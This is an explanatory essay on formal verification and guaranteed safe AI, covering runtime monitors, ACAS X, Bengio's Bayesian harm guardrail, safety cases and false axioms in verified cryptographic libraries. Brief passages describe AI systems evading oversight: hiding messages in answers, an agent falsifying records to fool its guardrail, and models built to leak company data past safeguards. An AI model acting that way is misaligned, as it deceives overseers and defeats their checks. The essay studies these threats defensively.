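The standard theorem shows only that the left side can't be larger than the right. The two sides are equal if the specification matches the concept exactly, as when O is a coin flip and I is a correct record of it. So the axiom has to rule out a perfect match, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Still, the conclusion is very plausible for harm, because people disagree about hard cases.

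A specification can also guarantee safety while containing little information about harm. Suppose half of all possible actions are harmful, so the entropy H(O) is 1 bit, and a cautious specification allows only a quarter of all actions, all of them harmless. It contains just 0.31 bits of information about harm because it also forbids many harmless actions. Young proposes the ratio of mutual information to entropy as a measure of how well a system is aligned with human values. This safe specification scores 0.31, while one that scores 0.99 could still allow a rare catastrophe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest cautious specifications like this, which are enough for safety without fully defining it. Their reply works wherever people can find enough actions that are clearly harmless and still useful.

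*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers a stronger theorem about AI systems that maximise a reward. Under its conditions, a reward function is safe to maximise only if it contains a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. One condition is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one crash is bad gives no information about whether another is. Real harms are far more alike than this condition assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification to be something that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising after that.

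Young also proved that an AI faces an NP-complete problem when it checks whether its own interpretation of its instructions is consistent, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Once someone has found a consistent interpretation, though, anyone can check it quickly. This suits guaranteed safe AI rather well, since the AI does the searching and a simple program does the checking.

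Young's alternative is to cap a machine's speed, force and reach in hardware. A robot that can't exceed 0.5 m/s stops in about 6 centimetres on the dry floor and 12.5 on the wet one, compared with 1 metre and 2 metres at full speed. The axiom about the floor could still be false, but the mistake would be much less dangerous. This approach needs its own axiom, that nobody can remove the cap, and it doesn't stop a chatbot from giving bad advice.

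### Which systems could have such a guarantee

In their 2025 reply to critics, the defenders of guaranteed safe AI described its scope much more narrowly than Tegmark and Omohundro had. They said it suits scientifically well-understood fields that are not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. They did not think it was a promising way to make chatbots safe. The AI systems they had in mind might be too dangerous for people to talk to, but could not discover new physics by calculation alone.

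They also explained how to get useful work from an AI that might hide messages in its answers. People ask it a precise question and require a proof that its answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it communicates at most one bit. This is a clever solution for scheduling power stations, if people can state the problem so precisely that it has only one solution, but few questions people ask a chatbot have a single provably correct answer.

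The narrower claim is far easier to defend, but it weakens the case for urgency. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs because AI might manipulate people, design weapons and exploit every flaw in society's defences. Proofs about grids and software would make some of those attacks harder without making the AI itself safe. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people will confine AI to narrow tools. Verifiable software will often perform worse than machine learning, and a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it.

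Dalrymple and colleagues gave eight examples of problems that their approach might solve. This table lists four of them, along with the chatbot. They differ greatly in what someone has to believe to accept a safety proof.

| System | What the world model has to describe | How well people could support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that translates programs from one language to another | The allowed inputs and the powers of an attacker | Well, since both programs are formal objects and the axioms resemble those of seL4 |
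| Automated car | Roads, weather, sensors and other road users | Partly, since engineers can measure brakes but have to choose which human behaviours to include |
| AI that diagnoses patients | The human body and the causes of disease | Poorly, except for narrow rules such as a maximum dose |
| AI that plans interventions in the climate | The climate under each intervention | Poorly, since nobody can try the plan on a spare planet |
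| Chatbot | Its readers and whatever they do next | Hardly at all |

The critics' objections have little force against the program translator, because nobody needs a theory of biology or a definition of harm to show that two programs do the same thing. The replies succeed for the car if its makers present the theorem as conditional and publish the conditions. Even the error bound has no clear meaning for the climate. Heitzig doubted that probabilities make sense for unique, large-scale events, and an intervention in the climate would be one. Engineers can estimate ε for a braking robot by making it brake many times, but they would have only one chance to test their model of the climate.

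## 2014 to 2026: ways to test a world model or rely on it less

Nobody can prove that a world model is true, but people can look for signs that it is false. They can compare it with a machine's sensor readings while the machine runs, or check the machine's decisions against a separate model before anyone uses the machine. They can also use several models at once, or record the evidence and doubts about each assumption. Each of these methods helps but depends on some further assumption that it can't test.

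### ModelPlex: checking the model while the machine runs

In *ModelPlex* (2014), Mitsch and Platzer described a way to check whether a safety proof still applies to a machine while it is moving. They wrote that "all bets are off" if the machine's behaviour no longer fits the model.

ModelPlex checks whether the model could have produced the latest sensor readings. It checks this rather than the safety property itself because a mismatch with the model shows up earlier, whereas an alarm that sounds when the robot touches the wall comes too late. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) points out that a program can sometimes stop and recover after an error, but a robot can't go back in time.

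The check starts as a logical formula stating that some run of the model leads from the previous readings to the new ones. Evaluating that formula directly would be too slow, because the model contains loops and differential equations. So before anyone switches the robot on, a theorem prover reduces it to simple arithmetic. For a robot whose brakes should slow it by at least 2 m/s², one condition while it is braking is

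new speed ≤ old speed − 2 × time elapsed

The prover also shows that the original formula holds whenever the arithmetic check passes. This guards against mistakes people make when they write such conditions by hand, such as testing a limit at the end of an interval but not at the start.

The longer version of the paper, Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* (2016), describes three monitors. On the braking robot, they would work like this:

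- The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect. At 2 m/s, with 0.1 seconds between decisions, the verified rule allows the robot to accelerate only if it is more than 1.42 metres from the wall. If a learned controller tries to accelerate at 1.2 metres, the monitor discards the command and the robot brakes.
- The model monitor compares successive readings. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the speed should be at most 1.8 m/s. On a mopped floor it is 1.9, so the monitor raises an alarm.
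- The prediction monitor checks whether a limited departure from the model could make the robot unsafe before the next decision. If so, the fallback takes over early.

Engineers already used an arrangement called Simplex, which switches from an unverified controller to a trusted one when something looks wrong. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitors are correct and checks the whole model, not just the controller.

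A monitor can detect a false axiom too late to prevent a crash. If the robot first brakes 1 metre from the wall, the alarm sounds after it has rolled about 20 centimetres. The fallback is to brake, which the robot is already doing, but it needs 2 metres to stop on the wet floor, so it hits the wall. The monitor would be far more useful if the robot tapped its brakes 3 metres from the wall, because it would still have room to stop after the alarm.

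Mitsch and Platzer's theorems give a stronger guarantee against bad controller commands than against departures from the model. Replacing a bad command before it takes effect keeps the robot safe. But if the physical world has departed from the model, the theorem guarantees recovery only in the model, and only if the fallback had started when the departure began.

Imperfect sensors delay the alarm further. Suppose the speedometer can be off by up to 0.1 m/s in either direction. The monitor must not raise the alarm while some pair of true speeds within that margin would fit the model. On the wet floor it may then need 0.4 seconds to detect the problem, during which the robot travels 72 centimetres.

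The remaining assumption is that the real machine stays within some known distance of the model. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible without such a limit. The fallback also has to work in the conditions that triggered it. On a floor that stays wet, the robot needs as much room as if its engineers had assumed 1 m/s² in the original proof.

### ACAS X: checking decisions before anyone relies on them

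A robot can usually stop as a fallback, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers need to know before take-off that its collision warnings are good.

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that has warned pilots of collisions for decades. ACAS X gives vertical instructions, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses them from an enormous table of scores, which its designers computed from a simplified model of how two aircraft move. The model includes a large penalty if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Each instruction also carries a small penalty, since pilots won't accept a system that keeps interrupting them.

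The table was too big to verify directly, so in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues proved theorems about the instructions instead. For each instruction, they worked out all the positions of the other aircraft for which a pilot who obeys will avoid a near-collision. They could then look up any situation in the table and check whether its instruction was safe there.

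For example, two aircraft are flying level at the same height, closing head-on at 800 feet per second, when ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The model assumes that the pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. At those limits, the aircraft needs another 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. In the full 10.6 seconds the two close by about 8,400 feet, so they must start more than about 8,900 feet apart for the pilot to gain 100 feet before they come within 500 feet of each other. If they start at that distance and the pilot takes 10 seconds to react, the aircraft has risen by little more than a foot when they come within 500 feet.

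A longer version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), checked all 648 billion situations stored in one version of the table, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The team first tested whether each new instruction would be safe if the pilot followed it forever. In about 15 billion situations it was not, although a safe alternative existed. Many of these were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with a mild instruction and strengthens it later. The team then proved a more lenient condition, which also accepts an instruction if a later one can still correct it. Between 32 million and 899 million situations failed that test, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react. Even some of these may be safe, because the theorems give conditions that are enough for safety but not always necessary.

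In one failure the check found, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. Another, 600 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and they will pass in 20 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, the first aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the second. The table's instruction to the first aircraft is "do not climb". If its pilot levels off at once and receives no further instruction, it will pass within about 30 feet of the second.

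The designers of ACAS X had already found this flaw by simulation and were correcting it. They simulated large numbers of encounters, including some from recorded flights, in more realistic detail than the theorems allow. But simulations cover only the encounters that someone runs, while each theorem covers every position in a region. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that their check of the table was also only a very thorough test, because ACAS X estimates scores for situations between the stored ones.

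Their theorems also assume that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant vertical speed, and that ACAS X knows exactly where both aircraft are. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticised earlier analyses because their severe restrictions on the other aircraft limited what the analyses could guarantee in real encounters.

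The assumption about pilots is harder to remove. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. A theorem about pilots who obey TCAS doesn't cover a pilot who obeys the controller. Jeannin and colleagues left the reaction time as a symbol, like b in the robot's safety rule, so somebody still has to measure how quickly real pilots react.

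### Keeping many theories at once

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider the problem that several theories may fit the evidence but differ on what is dangerous. They imagine a committee of experts, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows who. If the committee averages its members' risk estimates, the majority may outvote the expert who is right. If it uses the most pessimistic member's estimate, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate. But some pessimists hold theories that the evidence has almost ruled out, and following their estimates would mean forbidding almost everything.

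Their solution is a guardrail that uses only theories that are still plausible. Each theory has a prior probability, and predicts both what the agent will observe and how likely an action is to cause harm. A theory's posterior is its probability given the evidence so far. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior, and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.

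The guarantee is that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory kept

This holds at every moment and for every action the agent considers. It doesn't require the observations to be independent, so the agent's own actions may influence them. The proof is short:

1. The observations come from the true theory, so they tend to support it. More exactly, 1 divided by its posterior never rises on average.
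2. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.
3. So with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.
4. That is more than α, so the guardrail keeps the true theory, and the highest estimate among the theories kept is at least as high as the true risk.

Suppose there are three theories about the robot's floor. The robot stops within a metre 99% of the time if the floor is dry, 90% if it is damp, and 50% if someone has just mopped it. The theories have priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For a 95% guarantee whichever theory is true, α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so we use 0.004. The robot makes some test stops in open space, and every one is shorter than a metre. The last two columns give the chance that the robot would hit a wall if it braked a metre away.

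| Test stops | Dry | Damp | Mopped | Average risk | Highest risk among theories kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.716 | 0.269 | 0.015 | 4.2% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.838 | 0.162 | 0.0002 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 0.998 | 0.002 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 1% |

If the owner accepts a 5% risk, a guardrail that uses the average would let the robot brake a metre from the wall after three tests. The cautious guardrail would wait until it drops the damp theory, after 51 tests. But if the floor really is mopped, there is a 1 in 64 chance that six short stops in a row will lead the cautious guardrail to drop the right theory. The δ in the guarantee allows for this kind of bad luck.

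It doesn't allow for a true theory that is missing from the list. None of the three theories includes a frayed brake cable, for example. A missing theory has a prior of zero, so no positive α is small enough to include it, and no number of test stops can raise its probability. More evidence then favours whichever theory on the list best predicts the observations, even if that theory is quite wrong about the danger. An infra-Bayesian agent, which also prepares for the worst case in a set, has the same weakness.

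Bengio and colleagues tried the guardrail on a simulated gambling game that explodes if a reward is too high. The agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, over 10,000 games. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With a large α, the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averages over theories, and sometimes worse on both deaths and rewards. The game had 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below 0.00005. The main assumption, that the right rule is on the list, always held, so the experiment tested how much reward the agent lost to caution but not what happens when that assumption is false.

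### Scientist AI and Engineer AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), from Yoshua Bengio's group, builds a larger design called Scientist AI around this idea. Scientist AI would have a world model that generates causal theories to explain data, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would have no lasting goals and would only answer questions. People could ask it how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high.

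Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the design, but no published system seems to implement all of it. The harm bounds and the exploding game are far from a world model that could judge an AI agent's plans. The open problems that Bengio and colleagues list include computing the posteriors efficiently, searching for a cautious theory while the agent waits, and correcting for errors in the neural networks that would make these estimates.

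Simpler predictive guardrails have a mixed record. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the consequences of an agent's actions. On office-style computer tasks, when the agent received the predictions only as advice, it followed safety rules less well with two of the four models tested. When the guardrail could block actions, all four followed the rules better on those tasks, but this took about six times as much computation. On simulated household chores, blocking increased the share of tasks confirmed as safely completed for only one model.

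The predictors often had good overall accuracy but missed many of the risky cases, and they were less accurate further ahead. Some of the safety gains remained even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit must come from something other than accurate prediction, perhaps just from making the agent reconsider. These guardrails used a single prediction instead of many weighted theories, so the results don't refute Bengio's bound. They do suggest that a guardrail can look successful in tests even when its world model is poor.

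In January 2026, Robert Worden's *AI and World Models* proposed "Engineer AI" as a companion to Scientist AI. Engineer AI only designs devices, such as computer programs. With each design, it must supply a theory of how the device works that is simple enough for people to use in proofs. A conventional program, not another AI, then checks the proofs. Engineer AI would settle as much as possible before anyone uses the device, rather than judge each action as it comes up, as Scientist AI would.

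Worden tried the idea on several online AI services with a small geometry problem. A circle crosses the x-axis at a and b and the y-axis at c, and the AI has to write a program for its area and explain why it works. The answer is

area = π × (Y² + (a − b)²/4), where Y = (c² + ab)/2c

Most of the services got this right, but some programs were wrong and some explanations didn't match the program. A proof checker would catch both kinds of mistake if the AI had to write its explanation as a formal proof. The proof would also need the easily overlooked axiom that c is not zero, because the formula divides by 2c.

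Unlike geometry, most useful devices require axioms about the outside world. Worden accepts that Engineer AI would still depend on a world model, and argues that this model must cover people and society as well as physics, which he calls a daunting challenge. He also argues that nobody can trust a system without a simple theory of how it works. His example is a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin, where passing 120 tests shows only that those 120 answers are right.

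ACAS X is a partial counterexample to Worden's objection. It also relies on a huge table, and Jeannin and colleagues checked every stored situation against theorems about flight without needing a theory of the table. That worked because seven quantities describe an encounter between two aircraft. Worden's objection is much stronger for chatbots, because nobody could list every situation a chatbot might encounter.

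### Safety cases that record their own doubts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine proofs, tests, monitors and expert judgement. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants.

Since 2020 Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0. Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each. They must separate what they measured ("all 40 test stops were shorter than a metre") from what they want to conclude ("the floor always allows braking at 2 m/s²"), and justify the step between the two. They also look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or an argument might fail. They record each defeater and either answer it or openly accept the remaining risk. The aim is that no remaining credible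 doubt would change the decision.

Part of a case for the braking robot might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Known doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor allows braking at 2 m/s² | 40 test stops | The tests were all on a dry floor | Keep the robot parked while anyone mops |
| The robot reacts within 0.1 seconds | Timing of the code | Nobody timed it with a low battery | Repeat the test before use |
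| The distance sensor is accurate to 2 centimetres | Calibration against a ruler | It may not see glass doors | Unresolved, so keep the robot out of the lobby |

Here the mopped floor is an explicit doubt that someone has to answer, whereas the original proof left it implicit in the value of b. Van Wesel and Goodloe likewise urged designers to state every assumption, so that people could recognise situations where a system might behave unpredictably.

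Researchers have begun to write such cases for advanced AI. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched one for an imaginary AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak its secrets. The evidence would come from a red team that builds models to leak data past the company's safeguards. The argument also depends on three assumptions: that the red team gets its models to perform as well as they can, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the company extrapolates cautiously from the results. The same year Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model isn't capable enough to help much with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence, though trying to do so improved the case.

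Learned world models make these cases harder to write. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that such a model may predict well without containing the conditions under which a safety claim holds. A car's cameras, planner, simulator, monitors and safety case may also each use a different idea of acceptable risk, in which case evidence from the simulator may not support the claim it is used for in the safety case. Heiser objected to compiling seL4 with CompCert for a similar reason.

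A safety case still depends on somebody thinking of the doubt that matters and somebody else acting on it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official 2009 review found that it had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Assurance 2.0's search for defeaters is a good way to counter that assumption if the searchers want to find problems. Worden remarks that any competent lawyer could raise many "yes, but" objections to an AI system, and a company might benefit from hiring one before it writes the case.

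### Drift, novelty and systems that change their surroundings

The methods differ most in how they cope when the world stops matching the model.

| Method | Slow drift, such as worn tyres | Sudden novelty, such as a snapped brake cable | A system that changes its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | Raises an alarm once braking falls below the limit | Raises an alarm quickly, perhaps too late | Detects only changes that its sensors measure |
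| Check before use | Misses it until someone repeats the check | Misses it unless the model includes it | Misses it unless the model includes it |
| Many theories | Adapts if a theory on the list allows for change | Gives no guarantee if no theory on the list includes it | Covers it if the true theory is on the list |
| Safety case | Depends on regular reviews | Depends on someone having foreseen it | Depends on someone having foreseen it |

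Monitors are the best of the four at catching slow drift, especially if engineers also log how close each reading comes to the limit. Tyres that once gave 2.6 m/s² and now give 2.1 haven't triggered an alarm, but the decline is a reason to replace them.

A Bayesian guardrail can be slow to adjust here. In the example with three floors, each long stop multiplies the odds of the damp theory over the dry one by ten. After 60 short stops in a row, one long stop is enough for the guardrail to give the damp theory significant weight again. After 600, it takes at least 23. The long record of success counts so heavily because all three theories assume that the floor never changes. Adding a theory in which the floor can change would fix this, but someone has to think of adding it.

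None of the methods deals well with sudden novelty. A monitor at least doesn't need to know what went wrong. It can detect that the robot isn't slowing down, even without a concept of a cable. But to survive, the robot needs a second brake that doesn't use the same cable, and designers have to install it beforehand.

A system that changes its surroundings can undermine the evidence for its own safety. If the designers of ACAS X made it warn pilots more often, more of its instructions might count as safe under Jeannin and colleagues' theorems. But pilots who hear too many needless warnings may start to ignore them, which would make the assumption that they comply within 5 seconds less accurate. Past data may not reveal this, because records of how pilots respond to rare warnings are weak evidence of how they would respond to frequent ones. Zou stresses that predicting what usually happens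 is different from predicting what will happen after a deliberate change.

An AI agent could also change its surroundings by tampering with the guardrail's evidence. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one that defines harm as something bad happening and another that defines it as someone recording something bad. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so evidence cannot tell them apart. If the agent ever falsifies a record, the false data will favour the second theory, under which the agent has done nothing wrong. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until then, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

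## 2025 and 2026: false axioms in verified cryptographic code

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found false axioms and wrong specifications in cryptographic code that came with machine-checked proofs. Such code should be easier to verify than a robot, because it mostly does arithmetic and nobody has to model a physical environment or human operators.

### A verified protocol that accepted false statements

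A zero-knowledge proof lets one person, Alice, convince another, Bob, that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For example, Alice can show that she knows a password without telling Bob what it is. The protocol should be sound, meaning that Alice can't convince Bob of something false except by extraordinary luck, and zero-knowledge, meaning that Bob learns nothing about the secret.

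*Boosting the Performance of High-Assurance Cryptography* (Dittmer, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2023) used EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, to prove both properties for a protocol called line-point zero knowledge. A tool then turned the EasyCrypt model into a working program. The paper listed what readers had to trust: EasyCrypt, the translation tool, a compiler and several unverified libraries. The model was not on that list, and *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) showed that it was flawed. The attacks in the 2025 paper could make an honest Bob accept false statements and could let Bob recover Alice's secret.

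In this protocol, Alice hides each number on a line. A trusted dealer gives Alice two random numbers, a and b, and gives Bob a secret number α along with the value v = aα + b. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. To commit to a number w, Alice sends m = w − b. Bob adds this to v:

v + m = aα + w

If Alice later reveals a, Bob can work out w. To convince Bob that w is a different number, Alice would have to send a false a that still fits, which means guessing α. With a prime near 2⁶¹, a guess succeeds about once in two billion billion tries.

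Alice's statement is a calculation that should equal zero. Alice commits to the inputs and to the result of every multiplication, so Bob must check that the final result is zero and that each committed product equals the product of its factors. The protocol's description includes both checks, but the code for Bob printed in the 2023 paper checks only that the final result is zero.

Alice can then cheat easily. Suppose the dealer gives Alice a = 3 and b = 2 for the last multiplication, and gives Bob α = 5 and v = 17. Whatever the true result is, Alice sends m = −2 and reveals a = 3. Bob calculates 17 − 2 = 15, sees that this equals 3 × 5, and accepts that the result is zero. Oechsner and colleagues may have exploited a different flaw, but they report the same outcome, even though EasyCrypt had accepted a theorem that Alice could fool Bob at most once in q tries, where q is the size of the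 prime.

Cryptographers usually define zero knowledge by saying that Bob learns nothing if a simulator that doesn't know the secret could produce messages just like Alice's. Dittmer and colleagues took their definitions from *Machine-checked ZKP for NP-relations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021), which covers three-message protocols, and adapted them to a protocol in which Alice sends only one message. Oechsner and colleagues found that the inherited model was deficient for protocols of this kind. No proof checker could have detected the error, because it was in the definition.

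They also found a gap in the 2022 pen-and-paper proof for the version of the protocol that Dittmer and colleagues had built on. Depending on how one reads the protocol and its security claim, a malicious Bob might learn the secret. In the formula above, if α is 0, then v = b, and Bob gets w just by adding v and m. A random α is almost never 0, so the protocol is safe from this attack only if Bob can't choose α.

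Vitor Pereira co-wrote the 2021, 2023 and 2025 papers, so one of the people who exposed the errors had helped build the system.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust, and hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to a public key. Cryspen verifies parts of libcrux with the proof assistant F*. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine of them in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

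Some of the nine were serious. One, a mistake about byte order on certain processors, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In hpke-rs, a counter that should give every message a different number went back to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and repeated numbers can let an attacker forge messages.

Another was in ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. In its smallest version, a verifier must reject a signature if any of certain numbers in it reaches 130,994. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), libcrux compared them with 262,066 instead (CE Labs is another name for Cryspen). The signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything.

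The other four errors were in the formal statements meant to describe what correct code does. Three of them concerned ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys.

| Place | What the file stated | What it should have stated |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM, expanding compressed numbers | Add 1,664 before dividing, to round correctly | Add half of whatever the divisor is |
| ML-KEM, encryption | Add polynomials written in two different forms | Convert them to the same form first |
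| ML-KEM, unpacking bytes | Each unpacked number fits in 1 bit | Each fits in 12 bits |
| ML-DSA, multiplication | x times y is x × x | x times y is x × y |

The multiplication error shows how a set of axioms can contain a contradiction without anyone noticing. The fast version of ML-DSA uses processor instructions that multiply many pairs of numbers at once. F* can't be used to verify the processor itself, so the proofs need axioms about what these instructions do. Those axioms rely on a function that should multiply x by y, but someone typed x twice in its definition.

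The same file lists roughly five facts about the function, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero. Nobody proved these facts, and F* treats facts declared this way as axioms. The definition implies that 3 times 0 is 9, but the axiom implies that it is 0. Therefore 9 = 0, and from that F* could prove anything.

The contradiction stayed hidden because a label on the definition keeps it from Z3, the automatic solver that does much of F*'s reasoning, so Z3 works only from the axioms. Symbolic Software concludes that roughly forty axioms are provably false and that the solver would accept incorrect code. The second conclusion seems too strong. As long as the definition stays hidden, the axioms describe ordinary multiplication, which is what the chip does, so a proof that uses only them can still be right. But F* allows a proof to reveal a hidden definition, and any proof that revealed this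 one could prove any statement. The error did not harm running programs, since F* files are not part of the compiled code.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains that the ML-KEM errors survived because the build settings told F* to "admit" the relevant modules, which means accepting their claims without checking them. An admitted claim is an axiom, even if its author calls it something else. The developers had written a proof for the claim that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, fit in a single bit. F* would have had to reject that proof if it had checked it, but the settings admitted slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated test that turned on the full check. The project's status page still listed the module as verified.

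Symbolic Software also argues that finishing the proofs would only have shown that the code met a wrong specification. This is mistaken for the first two errors in the table. In both places the Rust code was correct and the specification was wrong, so an attempt to prove that they matched would have failed. For example, the specification expands a compressed 0 to 832 in one setting, while the Rust code correctly gives 0. Trying to finish the proofs would have been a good way to find both errors.

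Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both, but Amazon documented them systematically, ran its proofs automatically and stated clearly what the proofs cover. For instance, *Verified cryptographic code for everybody*, which describes some of Amazon's proofs, says that they cover only inputs of certain fixed lengths, chosen to exercise every branch of the code. That is a considerable limitation, but a user who knows about it can test other lengths.

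### What the hax translator leaves to trust

A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F*, so a proof about the F* version applies to the Rust program only if the two mean the same thing. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) looked for places where they don't. None of the translation's 35 steps is verified. Kobeissi wrote five pieces of code that pass functional tests but have a security gap that neither the tests nor F* would expose. These examples demonstrate what could go wrong and are not bugs in libcrux.

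Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* counts 113 operations that hax's F* library declares as axioms, about 19% of its model of integers. One of them is rotation, which shifts a number's bits to the left and puts any that fall off the end back on the right. Rotating the 32-bit number 1 by 16 places gives 65,536, and rotating it by 15 gives 32,768. But the axiom gives only the operation's type, which is that it takes two 32-bit numbers and returns a 32-bit number, so any 32-bit answer satisfies it for either rotation.

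ChaCha20, a common encryption method, rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. Symbolic Software warns that a much weaker version, with 15, 11, 7 and 6, would also pass verification. That depends on the specification. The weak version passes if the specification requires only that the program doesn't crash. If it requires the same operation with 16 places, F* can't prove that code using 15 meets it, because the axiom doesn't imply that the two results are equal. If it states where each bit should go, F* can't verify even the correct version. So the axiom is true but too weak, and tests against known answers protect better here than the proof does.

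A false axiom can do far more damage. Programmers who use hax can state a claim in a line that begins with "assume". The line does nothing when the Rust program runs, but F* treats the claim as an axiom. Kobeissi's example prepares a secret key for Ed25519, a signature scheme that requires the top bit of the key's last byte to be 0.

1. By mistake, the code sets this bit to 1. F* can work that out from the code.
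2. The next line assumes that the bit is 0.
3. So 1 = 0, and F* can prove every later claim about the function, including that the key has the required form.

F* reported that it had verified everything. Signing messages and checking the signatures would not have revealed the error either, because the scheme's arithmetic works for any key. Only a test of the prepared key itself would have revealed it.

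Two more demonstrations involve loops. An ML-DSA signer must discard any candidate signature that could leak information about the key and try again. To reason about such a loop, F* needs a number that gets smaller with every pass. If the programmer doesn't supply one, hax fills in 0 every time. Since 0 is never less than 0, F* can't prove anything about what the loop does, including that the signer discards the bad candidates. If the signer didn't discard them, an attacker could recover the key from about 1,000 signatures. Symbolic Software reported this to hax's maintainers before publishing and says the fix is one line of code.

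The remaining example depends on how the programmer compiles the code. When a number grows too large for its type, a Rust program compiled for testing stops, while one compiled for release silently wraps the number round. The F* version describes only the testing behaviour.

F* fully verified three of the five pieces of code. It rejected the two with loops, which Symbolic Software attributes to an unrelated limitation of F*. The firm also confirmed that hax provides real verification for code with simple arithmetic and loops that run a fixed number of times. In such code, F* must prove that numbers stay in range, and it rejects a function that doesn't return the result its programmer specified.

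### Cryspen's account, and Kobeissi's interest

Cryspen has made stronger claims about libcrux in some places than in others. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) sets out to explain how the company proved that its ML-KEM code never crashes and that it computes the right results. Cryspen's *libcrux* documentation is more cautious. It says that a "verified" badge means most or all of a component's default code is verified, and it warns that nobody has verified the compiled programs against leaks through timing and other side channels. It also says that the library is a pre-release and asks people to contact the maintainers before using it in real products.

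In February 2026, a week after Kobeissi's first findings, Bhargavan published *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, acknowledging bugs in unverified parts of libcrux, including one of Bhargavan's own. It also lists what users have to trust, including F*, hax, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. HACL*, an older verified library, had much the same pattern of bugs as CompCert. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in specifications, but more often users found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which is only about 1,800 lines long.

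Bhargavan added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software replied the same day with the three ML-KEM errors. The statement is defensible if "code" means the Rust program, because all four errors in the table were in specifications or proofs. But people value verified code because of its proofs, and here some of the proofs had wrong specifications or had never gone through the checker. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the library must pass verification again before developers merge it, which is hard to reconcile with settings that admit whole modules.

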